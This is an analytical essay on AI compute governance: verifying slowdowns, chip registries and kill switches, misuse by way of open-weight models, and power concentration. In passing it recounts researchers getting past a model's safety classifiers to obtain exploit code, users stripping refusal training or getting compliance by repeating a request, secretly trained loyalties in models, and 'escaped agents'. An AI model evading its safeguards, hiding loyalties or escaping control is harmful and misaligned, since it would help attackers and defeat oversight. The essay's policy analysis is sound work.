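Verification equipment doesn't solve this. A perfect set of taps could prove that a company trained a particular model with particular code, and the two governments could still disagree about whether the model was safe. Each would have reasons to judge its own companies' work leniently and its rival's harshly. They also can't simply exempt safety research, because studying how a model deceives people may involve making a model that is better at deceiving them.

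MIRI's draft avoids most of these decisions by making refusal the default. It still requires a list of permitted methods for medium-sized training runs, and the coalition would eventually have to agree that alignment was understood well enough to lift the ban. The governments might have decades to build expertise and trust before then, but the agreement could also collapse first.

### What has to exist beforehand

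The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies slow down "with essentially no further preparation". There are few frontier developers, and officials know where the largest data centres are. Chip registries and customer checks would therefore add less to a domestic slowdown than their supporters sometimes suggest. They would help mainly with smaller developers and companies that broke the law.

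Two rivals could probably also improvise a complete stop if both wanted one. They could exchange inspectors, install cameras and switch off training clusters, whose power use would fall visibly. Inspectors could find most of the chips from sales records that Nvidia and TSMC already keep. The weak point would be smuggled chips. At least 450,000 reached China in 2024 and 2025, about as many as Plan A's hypothetical covert project has, though they differ in computing power and are scattered among many owners. A registry started years before an agreement would make it harder to assemble such a stock unnoticed.

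Governments would need time to set up a slowdown in which data centres keep working and some development continues. Alexander reports that the verification technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Chips keep spreading in the meantime, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may start building secret sites once they understand what is at stake.

The three estimates from Plan A's author roughly indicate how much depends on preparation. A crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points over no slowdown, and governments might achieve most of that gain with improvised measures. A well-run slowdown adds another 45. Much of that second gain requires both verification technology and regulators who can recognise safe work, and nobody has shown how rival states would share the task of judging what is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, is more hopeful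 about partial success. In Mowshowitz's collection, he says that verification and very strong transparency would be enough to go "pretty far" even if governments carried out the rest badly.

Political will may come suddenly. Carlsmith expects it could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world, and Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as shocks that led to fairly quick international cooperation. But political will can also fade. Suppose a crisis made two governments willing to cooperate for three years, and verification technology took two years to build. If they started building it only after the crisis, they would have to spend two of those three years either halting AI development completely or trusting each other without proof. Research on taps, sensors and trusted data centres could shorten that wait, and governments can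 fund it now without restricting anyone's use of compute.

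## Limiting misuse if alignment is easy

If alignment is easy, much of the remaining danger comes from people who use aligned systems to do harm. Compute governance reduces that danger only if it makes capable models harder for them to get or to use on a large scale.

### Three ways to get a capable model

A malicious user can sign up for a company's AI service, run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), or train a new model. Chip tracking, compute thresholds and know-your-customer checks by cloud providers mainly affect training.

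| Route | Chip tracking | Training-compute threshold | Cloud KYC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's service | No effect | Puts duties on the developer, none on the user | Identifies the developer, not its users |
| Open weights on the user's own chips | Misses consumer hardware | Applies to the original developer, if at all | No effect |
| Open weights on rented chips | No effect on the tenant | Applies to the original developer, if at all | Notices only very large rentals |
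| Training a new model | Can reveal a large stock of chips | Applies if the run is large enough | Notices large rentals |

A company that keeps its weights private can screen every request, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that the company permanently loses these powers when it publishes the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an earlier AISI finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough. No compute threshold could cover so little training. AISI's testers did not need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after they repeated the request a few times.

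The user doesn't need a data centre to run an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier AI within a year. Someone who wants to run a larger model can rent a few dozen data-centre chips, an order too ordinary to attract a cloud provider's attention.

The compute rules work best against training a model from scratch, but criminals are least likely to get a model that way. The most recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, according to Astral Codex Ten, but anyone can download them for free.

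Specialised models are an exception because they can be dangerous without being large. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in three days. Similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon, and every compute threshold now in law is far too high to cover them.

A user can also take published weights and train them further. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said its model GLM-5.3 used the same base model as its predecessor and that every improvement came from later training. A group with the right skills could do the same with someone else's base model, and would need only enough compute for the extra training.

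### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more people can afford any given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which any given budget buys better performance.

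Performance can be modeled as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on training compute and f describes how efficiently that money turns into performance. As f improves, a small developer reaches the level that a large one reached earlier, but by then the large developer has reached a higher level. Leading developers also keep spending more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

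Epoch AI's estimates include an extreme case of the access effect. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP to train. It scored about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index as Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier and used roughly 86 times as much compute. This comparison greatly overstates the usual rate at which compute requirements fall, because Grok 4 was inefficient even for its time. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored higher with about an eighth of the compute.

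If dangerous capabilities appear first in the most expensive models, a few large developers will probably find them before anyone else can reproduce them. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use that time to prepare. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and defenders would use the strongest models to repair software before attackers can exploit it with weaker ones.

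This works only where being ahead helps the defender. A better model can find a program's flaws first, and the owner can then fix them. But someone making a biological weapon needs only a model that is good enough, and a better model may not help anyone find a cure. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a few months' warning would help much less against a biological weapon than against a software flaw.

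### How far open-weight models trail

Publishing a model's weights shortens the time defenders have to prepare, because others no longer have to wait until they can afford to train a similar model. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models is therefore a rough measure of that time.

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May. It counted an open-weight model as caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag grew to six months.

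Other measurements give longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of test explains some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which include some of the companies' strongest.

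Hacking ability matters more for misuse than a general score. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 at the long end of AISI's mid-2026 range, so the gap may no longer be shrinking.

Open-weight models are getting better at cyberattacks in absolute terms. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, the previous strongest open-weight model reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone gave it access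 to the network. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

A lag of several months is long enough to repair many known flaws, but software makers also have to get the repairs to users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

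### Controlling the model instead of the chips

In June 2026 the American government restricted access to a finished model without restricting anyone's compute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

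Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

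Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more innocent requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on Fable after 18 days. The government had already let a group of approved organisations return to Mythos.

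This kind of control has large advantages over controlling chips. It took effect within hours, and it was based on what the model could do, which a FLOP count indicates only roughly. It also let Anthropic give defenders the version with fewer safeguards while keeping it from the public.

But it works only while a company keeps the weights private. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable, including one from Moonshot, which publishes the weights of most of its models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was harmless. The American order did not affect those other models, and no order could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

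The developer of an open-weight model can at most delay publication. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test and strengthen the safeguards. The Firefox experiment came about two months after the delay ended.

Compute rules could support this kind of control by identifying which models governments should test before release. Amodei wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews currently leave out open-weight models. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would also have missed the leading open-weight models, at least until January 2026, since Epoch AI estimates that training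 them took between 4×10²⁴ and 6×10²⁴ FLOP.

### Which misuse needs visible compute

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for spreading defences across society is strong here, because many of those defences work whatever model the attacker has and wherever it runs. Pilz and colleagues mention screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which someone with a perfect recipe for a virus would still need in order to make it. Safeguards on models are less dependable, partly because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief.

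Open weights may also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped agents. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The main argument that compute rules still help is that compute limits how many copies of a model someone can run, as well as how good a model they can train. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud providers watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. Providers can cut off a customer, as Amazon did to Parler, a social network, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

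The compute needed for large-scale misuse can be estimated from the network attack, for which AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If an open-weight model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, one attempt takes less than six hours on one H100, by the same arithmetic as for running a model on a hard problem.

| Attacks in a month | H100s needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 |
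| 10,000 | about 80 |
| 1,000,000 | about 7,800 |

Chips often run less efficiently when they generate text, so the true numbers could be several times higher. Even so, a gang could attack 10,000 companies in a month with an order that no cloud provider would find unusual. Propaganda needs even less compute. The same model would need little more than a day on a single H100 to write a million posts of 500 tokens each.

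Only the order in the last row of the table would clearly stand out, and an attacker could still split it among several providers or run part of it on smuggled chips. Gomes proposes hardware that limits large jobs unless the chip can attest to what it is running. This would make large-scale misuse harder to hide, but chips already in use would lack this feature.

Chip controls can also delay misuse indirectly. Amodei argues that keeping advanced chips from China makes it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of American law, including models that developers later publish. He adds that distillation partly undermines these controls, because it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier. Plan A would go further and stop the training of new open-weight models. This would prevent misuse through newly published models, but it would also leave power somewhat less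 widely spread.

The third premise therefore holds for a group that tries to train its own frontier model, and for attacks that need thousands of chips at once. It is weak for hacking and propaganda on the scale criminals are likely to attempt, and for biological weapons, where one person with one successful design could do enormous harm. In the earlier formula, the part of b that comes from limiting misuse is probably positive but small. Most of it comes from delay, which helps only if defenders use the time.

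## Power concentration if alignment is easy

Criminals who want to misuse an aligned AI system first have to get access to one, but the people who build or command it already have access. If those people intend to take power, a system that reliably does what they intend will help them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why AI could make it easier to seize a country. Anyone who tries this today needs many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would let a much smaller group succeed. A head of state might openly replace much of the army and civil service with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer might secretly make the systems it sells to the army loyal to itself. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking,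 strategy and weapons design that nobody else could match.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, partly because some of the dynamics that could let misaligned AI systems seize power could also let the people controlling AI seize it.

### How compute rules could spread power

A group that wants exclusive access to the best AI needs many chips, both for research and for running copies of the finished system. If a registry shows each developer's share of compute, legislators and competitors can see when one developer is getting far ahead. A secret project would then have to get its chips without leaving a record. A government could also limit any one developer's share or supply compute to others.

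These measures do much less about the other two dangers. If a president openly staffed the army with AI, everyone would know whether or not a registry recorded the chips. Secret loyalties might take very little compute to train into a model, given that a few dozen examples can be enough to undo a model's safeguards, so someone would have to inspect the training itself to find them.

Plan A goes furthest in using compute rules to spread power. It predicts that if governments adopted it, about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading one by 2035. If the leader had 100 units and nine others had the minimum of 25 each, the leader would have 31% of the total of 325. Its share would be smaller if any of the others had more.

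A government could still control far more than that. If eight of those ten companies, including the leader, were in one country, they would have 275 of the 325 units. A government that could command all the companies on its territory would then control 85% of the group's compute.

Scott Alexander defends Plan A in Astral Codex Ten by comparing it with today's race, which he expects one company to win. That company's government would then merge with it, take it over or lose power to it. He argues that the plan's shared ceiling on capabilities prevents anyone from gaining a runaway advantage by being first, and that its slower pace gives legislatures time to write rules that protect their own role before the next generation of AI arrives.

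Smaller countries would receive some compute in return for joining, and they might also build their own. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) concludes that Europe and other mid-sized economies could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling their compute, though keeping up would take much more investment. In a survey reported in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 65% of respondents thought that a compute coalition in the Global South, or a major open-source release, would spread frontier capabilities more widely.

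But a country does not fully control compute that someone else can switch off. Plan A's eventual goal is for either China or the United States to be able to halt the chips in licensed data centres. If Brazil's share came with the same mechanism, Brazil could run its own AI only as long as both countries allowed it. In Astral Codex Ten's introduction to the plan, Alexander describes the other countries in the agreement as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

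Many countries already depend on private companies in a similar way. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models during a dispute. Plan A might therefore leave a small country no more dependent than it is now, but it would not make it independent.

### Closed weights and open algorithms

After 2030, Plan A would stop large companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models, but people could keep the ones they already had. Alexander accepts that this is a real loss of freedom, though perhaps a small one. If training a leading model costs $10 billion by then, instead of about $100 million, few companies may want to give the result away.

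Publishing weights helps spread power because no company or government can take a downloaded model back. That prevents a dictator from cutting off access, but it also means nobody can take the model away from a terrorist. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* credits open-weight models with preventing power concentration but adds that they require strong defences against misuse.

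Plan A would instead require companies to publish how they train their models. In its preferred version, described in *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, nearly all code, algorithms and experiments would become public almost immediately, while the weights and some of the training data would stay inside guarded research data centres. Anyone could buy compute there and run experiments on frontier models with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

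To keep model weights from leaking, each research site could send out only about one megabyte of data a second. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model are about 800 gigabytes, so a thief using the whole connection could copy them in about nine days. The limit protects larger models much better, so sites holding smaller ones would need other defences as well.

Publication would limit the concentration of power in ways that counting chips cannot. Competitors could copy a leader's methods instead of spending years rediscovering them. A developer that trained a secret loyalty into a model would leave a record, because American and Chinese monitors would log every step of the training. Secret loyalties would still be possible if the two governments colluded to hide them. Courts could check a company's complaint that a regulator was punishing it for political reasons, because judges would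 have the same technical evidence as the regulator.

Open algorithms are a poor replacement for open weights if the aim is to help small organisations. A company with a few dozen data-centre chips can run a large open-weight model. If it has only the algorithms, it must first train its own model, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At Alexander's price of $40,000 each, those chips cost more than $1 billion. Open algorithms would help a rival country or a large company challenge the leader, but would be much less useful to a newspaper or an opposition party that wanted a model nobody could take away.

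They would also help covert projects. The authors very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites. They accept the greater leakage because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects.

### How the same rules could concentrate power

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan* expects the leading AI companies to oppose publication because they would lose their main advantage over competitors. It expects much of the American executive branch to oppose it too, because publication would help a geopolitical rival. *Total research transparency would be nice* considers a more limited system of audits more likely. Because the ban on open weights has fewer powerful opponents, Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt it without the publication requirement.

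A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the LessWrong critique of Plan A, made this worry a general objection. The commenter argued that for nearly any plan that manages AI without concentrating power, there is a similar plan that also gives extra power to whoever carries it out, and those people would always have a reason to choose it. The commenter thought that only a complete halt to AI development avoided the problem.

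Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a consortium of several governments would be much less bad than a single global dictator. He thought Plan A did about as well on this as any plan so far, except perhaps a complete halt. He had said earlier that the plan would still work reasonably well without the open-weight ban. The team conceded that terrorists would then probably engineer pandemics eventually, but hoped the world would have strong enough defences by then. Removing the ban would therefore make power less concentrated but increase the risk of engineered pandemics.

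Kokotajlo's reply is fair as a comparison between plans, but it does not show that a government would carry out Plan A as written. Legislators could reduce the risk by putting the ban and the publication requirement in one law, with a clause that ends the ban if publication stops. A later legislature could remove the clause, though it would have to do so openly.

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes the most direct case against strict controls. Its writer, who posts as dsj and had a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls, disputes the idea that delay is the only downside of slowing AI. Strict control of the world's compute would give whoever ran it enormous power, and if democracies were weakening at the time, a political leader could use the controls to stay in power permanently. This might be worse than extinction,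 because it could include vast suffering. dsj thinks the controls would probably create more risk than they removed.

Supporters often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already control strictly. dsj replies that a state can track uranium without watching anyone who uses the electricity it generates. AI chips are useful for many harmless purposes, so strictly controlling them would intrude on the people and businesses that use them.

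In a later comment, dsj explained that the essay was about a catastrophe that many people worried about AI were ignoring and might be making more likely, and was not meant to deny that AI is dangerous. dsj also accepts some export controls and customer checks, so the argument is against strict control of who may use computing power, and applies only weakly to a record of who owns which chips.

How much power a halt switch would add also depends on what a government can do without one. In June 2026, a government order made Anthropic switch off two models within hours. A president could probably do the same to any large company in the country. A switch would add more power over companies that refused such an order, and over the many smaller chip owners whom officials would otherwise have to find and visit one by one.

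Regulation can also concentrate power without anyone abusing it. Suppose that registering chips, hosting inspectors and writing reports costs every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure). That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% for one with $100 million. The American state laws reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. A scheme for finding covert projects can't exempt small companies so easily, because a covert project could be disguised as one.

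Strict controls are most likely to follow a disaster, and the disaster may itself concentrate power. More than 60% of respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected a serious AI accident to concentrate frontier capabilities, and a similar share expected the same if a government nationalised a leading laboratory.

### Regulators that build no AI

A regulator can control a technology without owning it. Carlsmith cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but does not build them. An AI regulator could work the same way. Companies would still compete and keep secrets from one another, but before each potentially dangerous step they would have to convince the regulator that it was safe. The power to refuse permission could still be abused, but Carlsmith points out that governments already have this power over other new technologies.

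Carlsmith is much more worried about international controls, because no neutral body exists to run them. If an American company showed its methods to an international agency with Chinese staff, the US government would assume that China had them too. The two governments could avoid this problem by merging their work into one project, or one of them could become strong enough to impose rules on the other. Both solutions would concentrate power further. He particularly fears plans in which one country enforces restraint through AI-powered military dominance, even if that country is a democracy.

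Publishing the algorithms would leave inspectors with fewer secrets to leak and let several countries and companies continue separately. But the leading country would have to give up its lead in algorithms, and Carlsmith expects national security officials to resist this strongly.

He is unsure whether restraint concentrates power overall. A race also concentrates power, and a slower pace would give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. Governments that see no alignment problem might still want limits, to prevent a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy. But restraint could let authoritarian states catch up with democracies that are currently ahead. His uncertainty seems justified, because these effects depend on who holds the controls and what they can do with them.

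### One registry and one switch in three sets of hands

Suppose four AI developers hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's compute. A registry lists every large group of chips, and the chips stop working unless they regularly receive a signed permission. One year, the largest developer starts buying chips through shell companies for a secret project. The next year, shortly before an election, the president wants to shut down the smallest developer, which supplies the main opposition party. He accuses it of breaking security rules.

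Suppose an agency that answers to the legislature holds both tools. Its staff notice that unfamiliar companies are buying chips and storing them at the same site, and they demand an explanation. If they don't get one, they can ask a court to let them halt the site. If the president asks them to shut down the smallest developer, they have to show the court evidence of a violation. The agency could still fail, for instance if its officials hoped for jobs at the largest developer or if the president's party controlled both the legislature and the courts. Otherwise, the tools make it harder for either a company or the president to seize power.

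A president determined to stay in office could misuse the same tools. He could use the registry to see which companies have enough compute to resist him. If he discovered the largest developer's secret project, he could offer to ignore it in exchange for the developer's loyalty. He could then withhold permission from the smallest developer's chips, and the opposition would lose its AI systems in the middle of the campaign. Without the switch, he would need the company to obey or the police to raid its data centres, and some of those people might refuse. The switch removes the kind of obstacle that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think protects countries from coups.

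Joint control of the tools protects each state from the other much better than it protects citizens from their own government. If the country and its main rival hold the tools jointly, and either can halt the other's chips, the largest developer's project is at serious risk, because the rival has a strong reason to expose a secret project that might give the country a decisive lead. But the rival has little reason to protect the opposition party, and might even prefer the president.

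The switch also introduces a new danger. The LessWrong critique points out that a state could use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage by shutting down both countries' compute. An unstable leader might trigger a shutdown for no good reason. A state could also gain leverage in a dispute over trade or territory by threatening to use the switch.

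### What would change the outcome

The registry has to include the government's own chips. A president who wanted exclusive access to powerful AI could have the armed forces develop it, and a registry that exempted military data centres would not record the chips they used. Some locations might have to remain secret, but a legislative committee could still see how much compute each agency had.

It also matters who can read the registry. If only the president can, it mainly helps him find compute he does not control. If the agency regularly publishes each organisation's total, the opposition, the press and competing companies can also notice when someone is gaining too large a share. Totals alone would reveal little about where the chips are or what anyone does with them.

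Requiring a second key would make the switch harder to abuse but less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two independent authorities has a 5% chance of wanting an abusive halt and a 70% chance of supporting a necessary one.

| Who can order a halt | Chance of an abusive halt | Chance of a necessary halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One authority | 5% | 70% |
| Either of two | about 10% | 91% |
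| Only both together | 0.25% | 49% |

Plan A lets either government order a halt, because neither would trust an agreement that let its rival veto one. Within one country, requiring both the agency and a court to agree makes more sense if abuse is the main concern. The table assumes that the two authorities decide independently. If the president appoints the agency's head and controls the judges, requiring both to agree adds almost no protection.

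Time limits help when someone has already misused the system. A halt could end automatically after a few days unless a court renewed it, so a president could not win an election simply by delaying the hearing. Carlsmith similarly suggests expiring powers for international institutions, along with several independent oversight bodies and requirements that the institutions publish what they do.

All these safeguards are weakest in a country whose democracy is already failing, which is the situation that worries dsj. Once the agency has published the registry's totals, other people can keep copies, so a later government there can't easily erase the record of who had the chips. But a switch works for whoever controls it at the time. It also adds little to a domestic slowdown, since a government can already order a handful of large companies to stop. A country that wants insurance in case alignment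 is hard could therefore build the registry first and delay the switch until a rival is willing to accept one too.

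## What the infrastructure costs if it is never needed

Suppose a country builds a chip registry and requires customer checks, and alignment then turns out to be easy. The country will have spent money on tools it never needed for a slowdown, and it may have lost some trade. These costs are the insurance premium, because the country pays them whatever happens. If it also used the tools to slow AI development, the slowdown was a false alarm, and the resulting losses could be far larger than the premium.

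The premium for this insurance is the expense of building and running the infrastructure. It is separate from the harm of a false alarm, in which AI development is delayed unnecessarily. Opponents who reject a registry because delay would lead to deaths are counting that harm as part of the premium, while supporters who call the whole scheme cheap because location checks are cheap are leaving it out.

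### Building and running the tools

IAPS estimated that software-based location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed that a few dozen landmark servers would cover the world, since regions far from China and Russia need only a few each. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, but called these figures "extremely tentative". At those rates, forty servers would cost $300,000–900,000 over three years.

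Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of 100–500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. The demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used Google's cloud servers, so a government might save money by renting existing machines. Neither figure seems to include the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail a check. Hoefer argues that drawing useful conclusions from location data would also take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation.

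The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that staffing under that bill would cost the government $12 million by 2031, assuming that BIS, the export-control agency, would need the equivalent of ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. A separate bill would modernise the agency's computer systems for $99 million, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2026).

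The cost to companies is less clear. The budget office expects the Chip Security Act's mandates to cost them less than $214 million a year, but it doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as mandates. Nobody has a right to a licence, so the law treats these conditions as part of a voluntary agreement. Tracking would be one of the conditions for licensed exports, so the estimate omits what may be the chipmakers' largest expense. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would have the Commerce Department analyse the costs of chip security mechanisms before recommending any.

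Cloud customer checks would cost more than location checks because so many companies would have to carry them out. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these checks (Department of Commerce, 2024). According to DataBreachToday, the department estimated that the rule would affect up to 1,837 providers and resellers and cost them up to $170 million a year, or about $93,000 each. The rule was aimed at hackers as well as AI developers, so a scheme that applied only to customers renting thousands of chips would probably cost much less.

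Verifying an international slowdown is far more expensive. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost at single-digit billions of dollars for the initial hardware, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. For a $10 billion site, that is $10–100 million, close to Cankaya's estimate for network taps.

Enforcement costs less if a government relies on pings and sends inspectors only when something looks wrong. Pings are the better value in the CSET model that Tavenner describes, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting inspections in this way.

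All these sums are small compared with what the industry spends. The largest American technology companies now invest several hundred billion dollars a year, much of it in AI data centres. The higher estimate for landmark servers, the ten employees, the new computer systems and the cloud checks add up to about $210 million a year. That is 0.04% of annual investment, using a round figure of $500 billion. Plan A's equipment, at 1% of new construction, would cost up to $5 billion a year.

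The earlier illustrative calculation therefore overstated the premium, in critics' favor, by setting it at a thousandth of the loss from human extinction. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, a thousandth of the loss of 8 billion lives is $8 trillion. Ten years of Plan A's equipment would cost at most about $60 billion, less than 1% of that. There is little reason to object to the spending unless one thinks extinction is not a real possibility, in which case the smuggling and misuse it prevents would have to justify the money. That is plausible for the basic tools but much harder for Plan A's equipment.

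### Lost sales, political capital and false reassurance

The chip industry worries more about losing customers than about the price of landmark servers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that "complex, costly, and unproven" security features could undermine trust in American chips and make them harder to export. It gives no figure for lost sales. According to Transformer, foreign governments could come to distrust tracked chips and buy from Huawei instead.

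For now, the memory shortage leaves most buyers outside China with few alternatives to tracked chips, even from Huawei. While chips are this scarce, a tracked chip that one customer refuses will usually sell to another. The risk that tracking drives buyers to other suppliers will grow if supply catches up with demand or Huawei becomes a major exporter.

American chipmakers may lose the Chinese market anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that allowing sales of American chips does not appear to have changed China's drive to replace them. But this is weak evidence about a buyer in Malaysia, who might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia for years.

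Nvidia's behaviour suggests it can tolerate some tracking. Newsroom America reports that the company announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. Nvidia has since made the software compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. It probably would not have done this if it expected to lose many of them as customers, though it may have hoped to avoid a stricter law. IAPS thinks tracking could even increase trade, because the government would have less need for bans or licence requirements covering whole countries.

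The premium depends heavily on whether the chips can be switched off remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch. That removes one reason for foreign buyers to be suspicious, but it also means the bill gives the government no new power to halt chips. A buyer has much more to fear from a chip that Washington can turn off than from one that only confirms its location, so adding a switch would raise the premium considerably, even without counting the risk of abuse.

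The infrastructure also uses up political capital. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act for nineteen months, and its supporters have accepted longer deadlines. They could have put some of that effort into testing models or protecting them from theft. But many of them mainly want to keep chips out of China, so they have spared people worried about alignment much of the political work. Carlsmith warns that badly calibrated restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

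False reassurance may be the most serious of these side effects. If inspections are as predictable as Rehman fears, an owner might hide chips and still pass every one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials initially put the chance of a covert project at 20%. They then search with a system that detects half of such projects and find nothing. Their estimate should fall only to about 11%. If they wrongly believe the system detects 95%, they will put the chance at about 1% and may stop looking.

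IAPS compares imperfect location checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. The comparison is fair when the checks are used to catch ordinary smuggling. But a single missed project could defeat the purpose of a slowdown, a far greater harm than a missed spam email. Publishing realistic detection rates would cost almost nothing and reduce the danger.

### How much a needless slowdown would cost

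The harm from a false alarm depends on what the world would have gained by going faster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers this from the point of view of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill them if they wait too long. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

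His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is x, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

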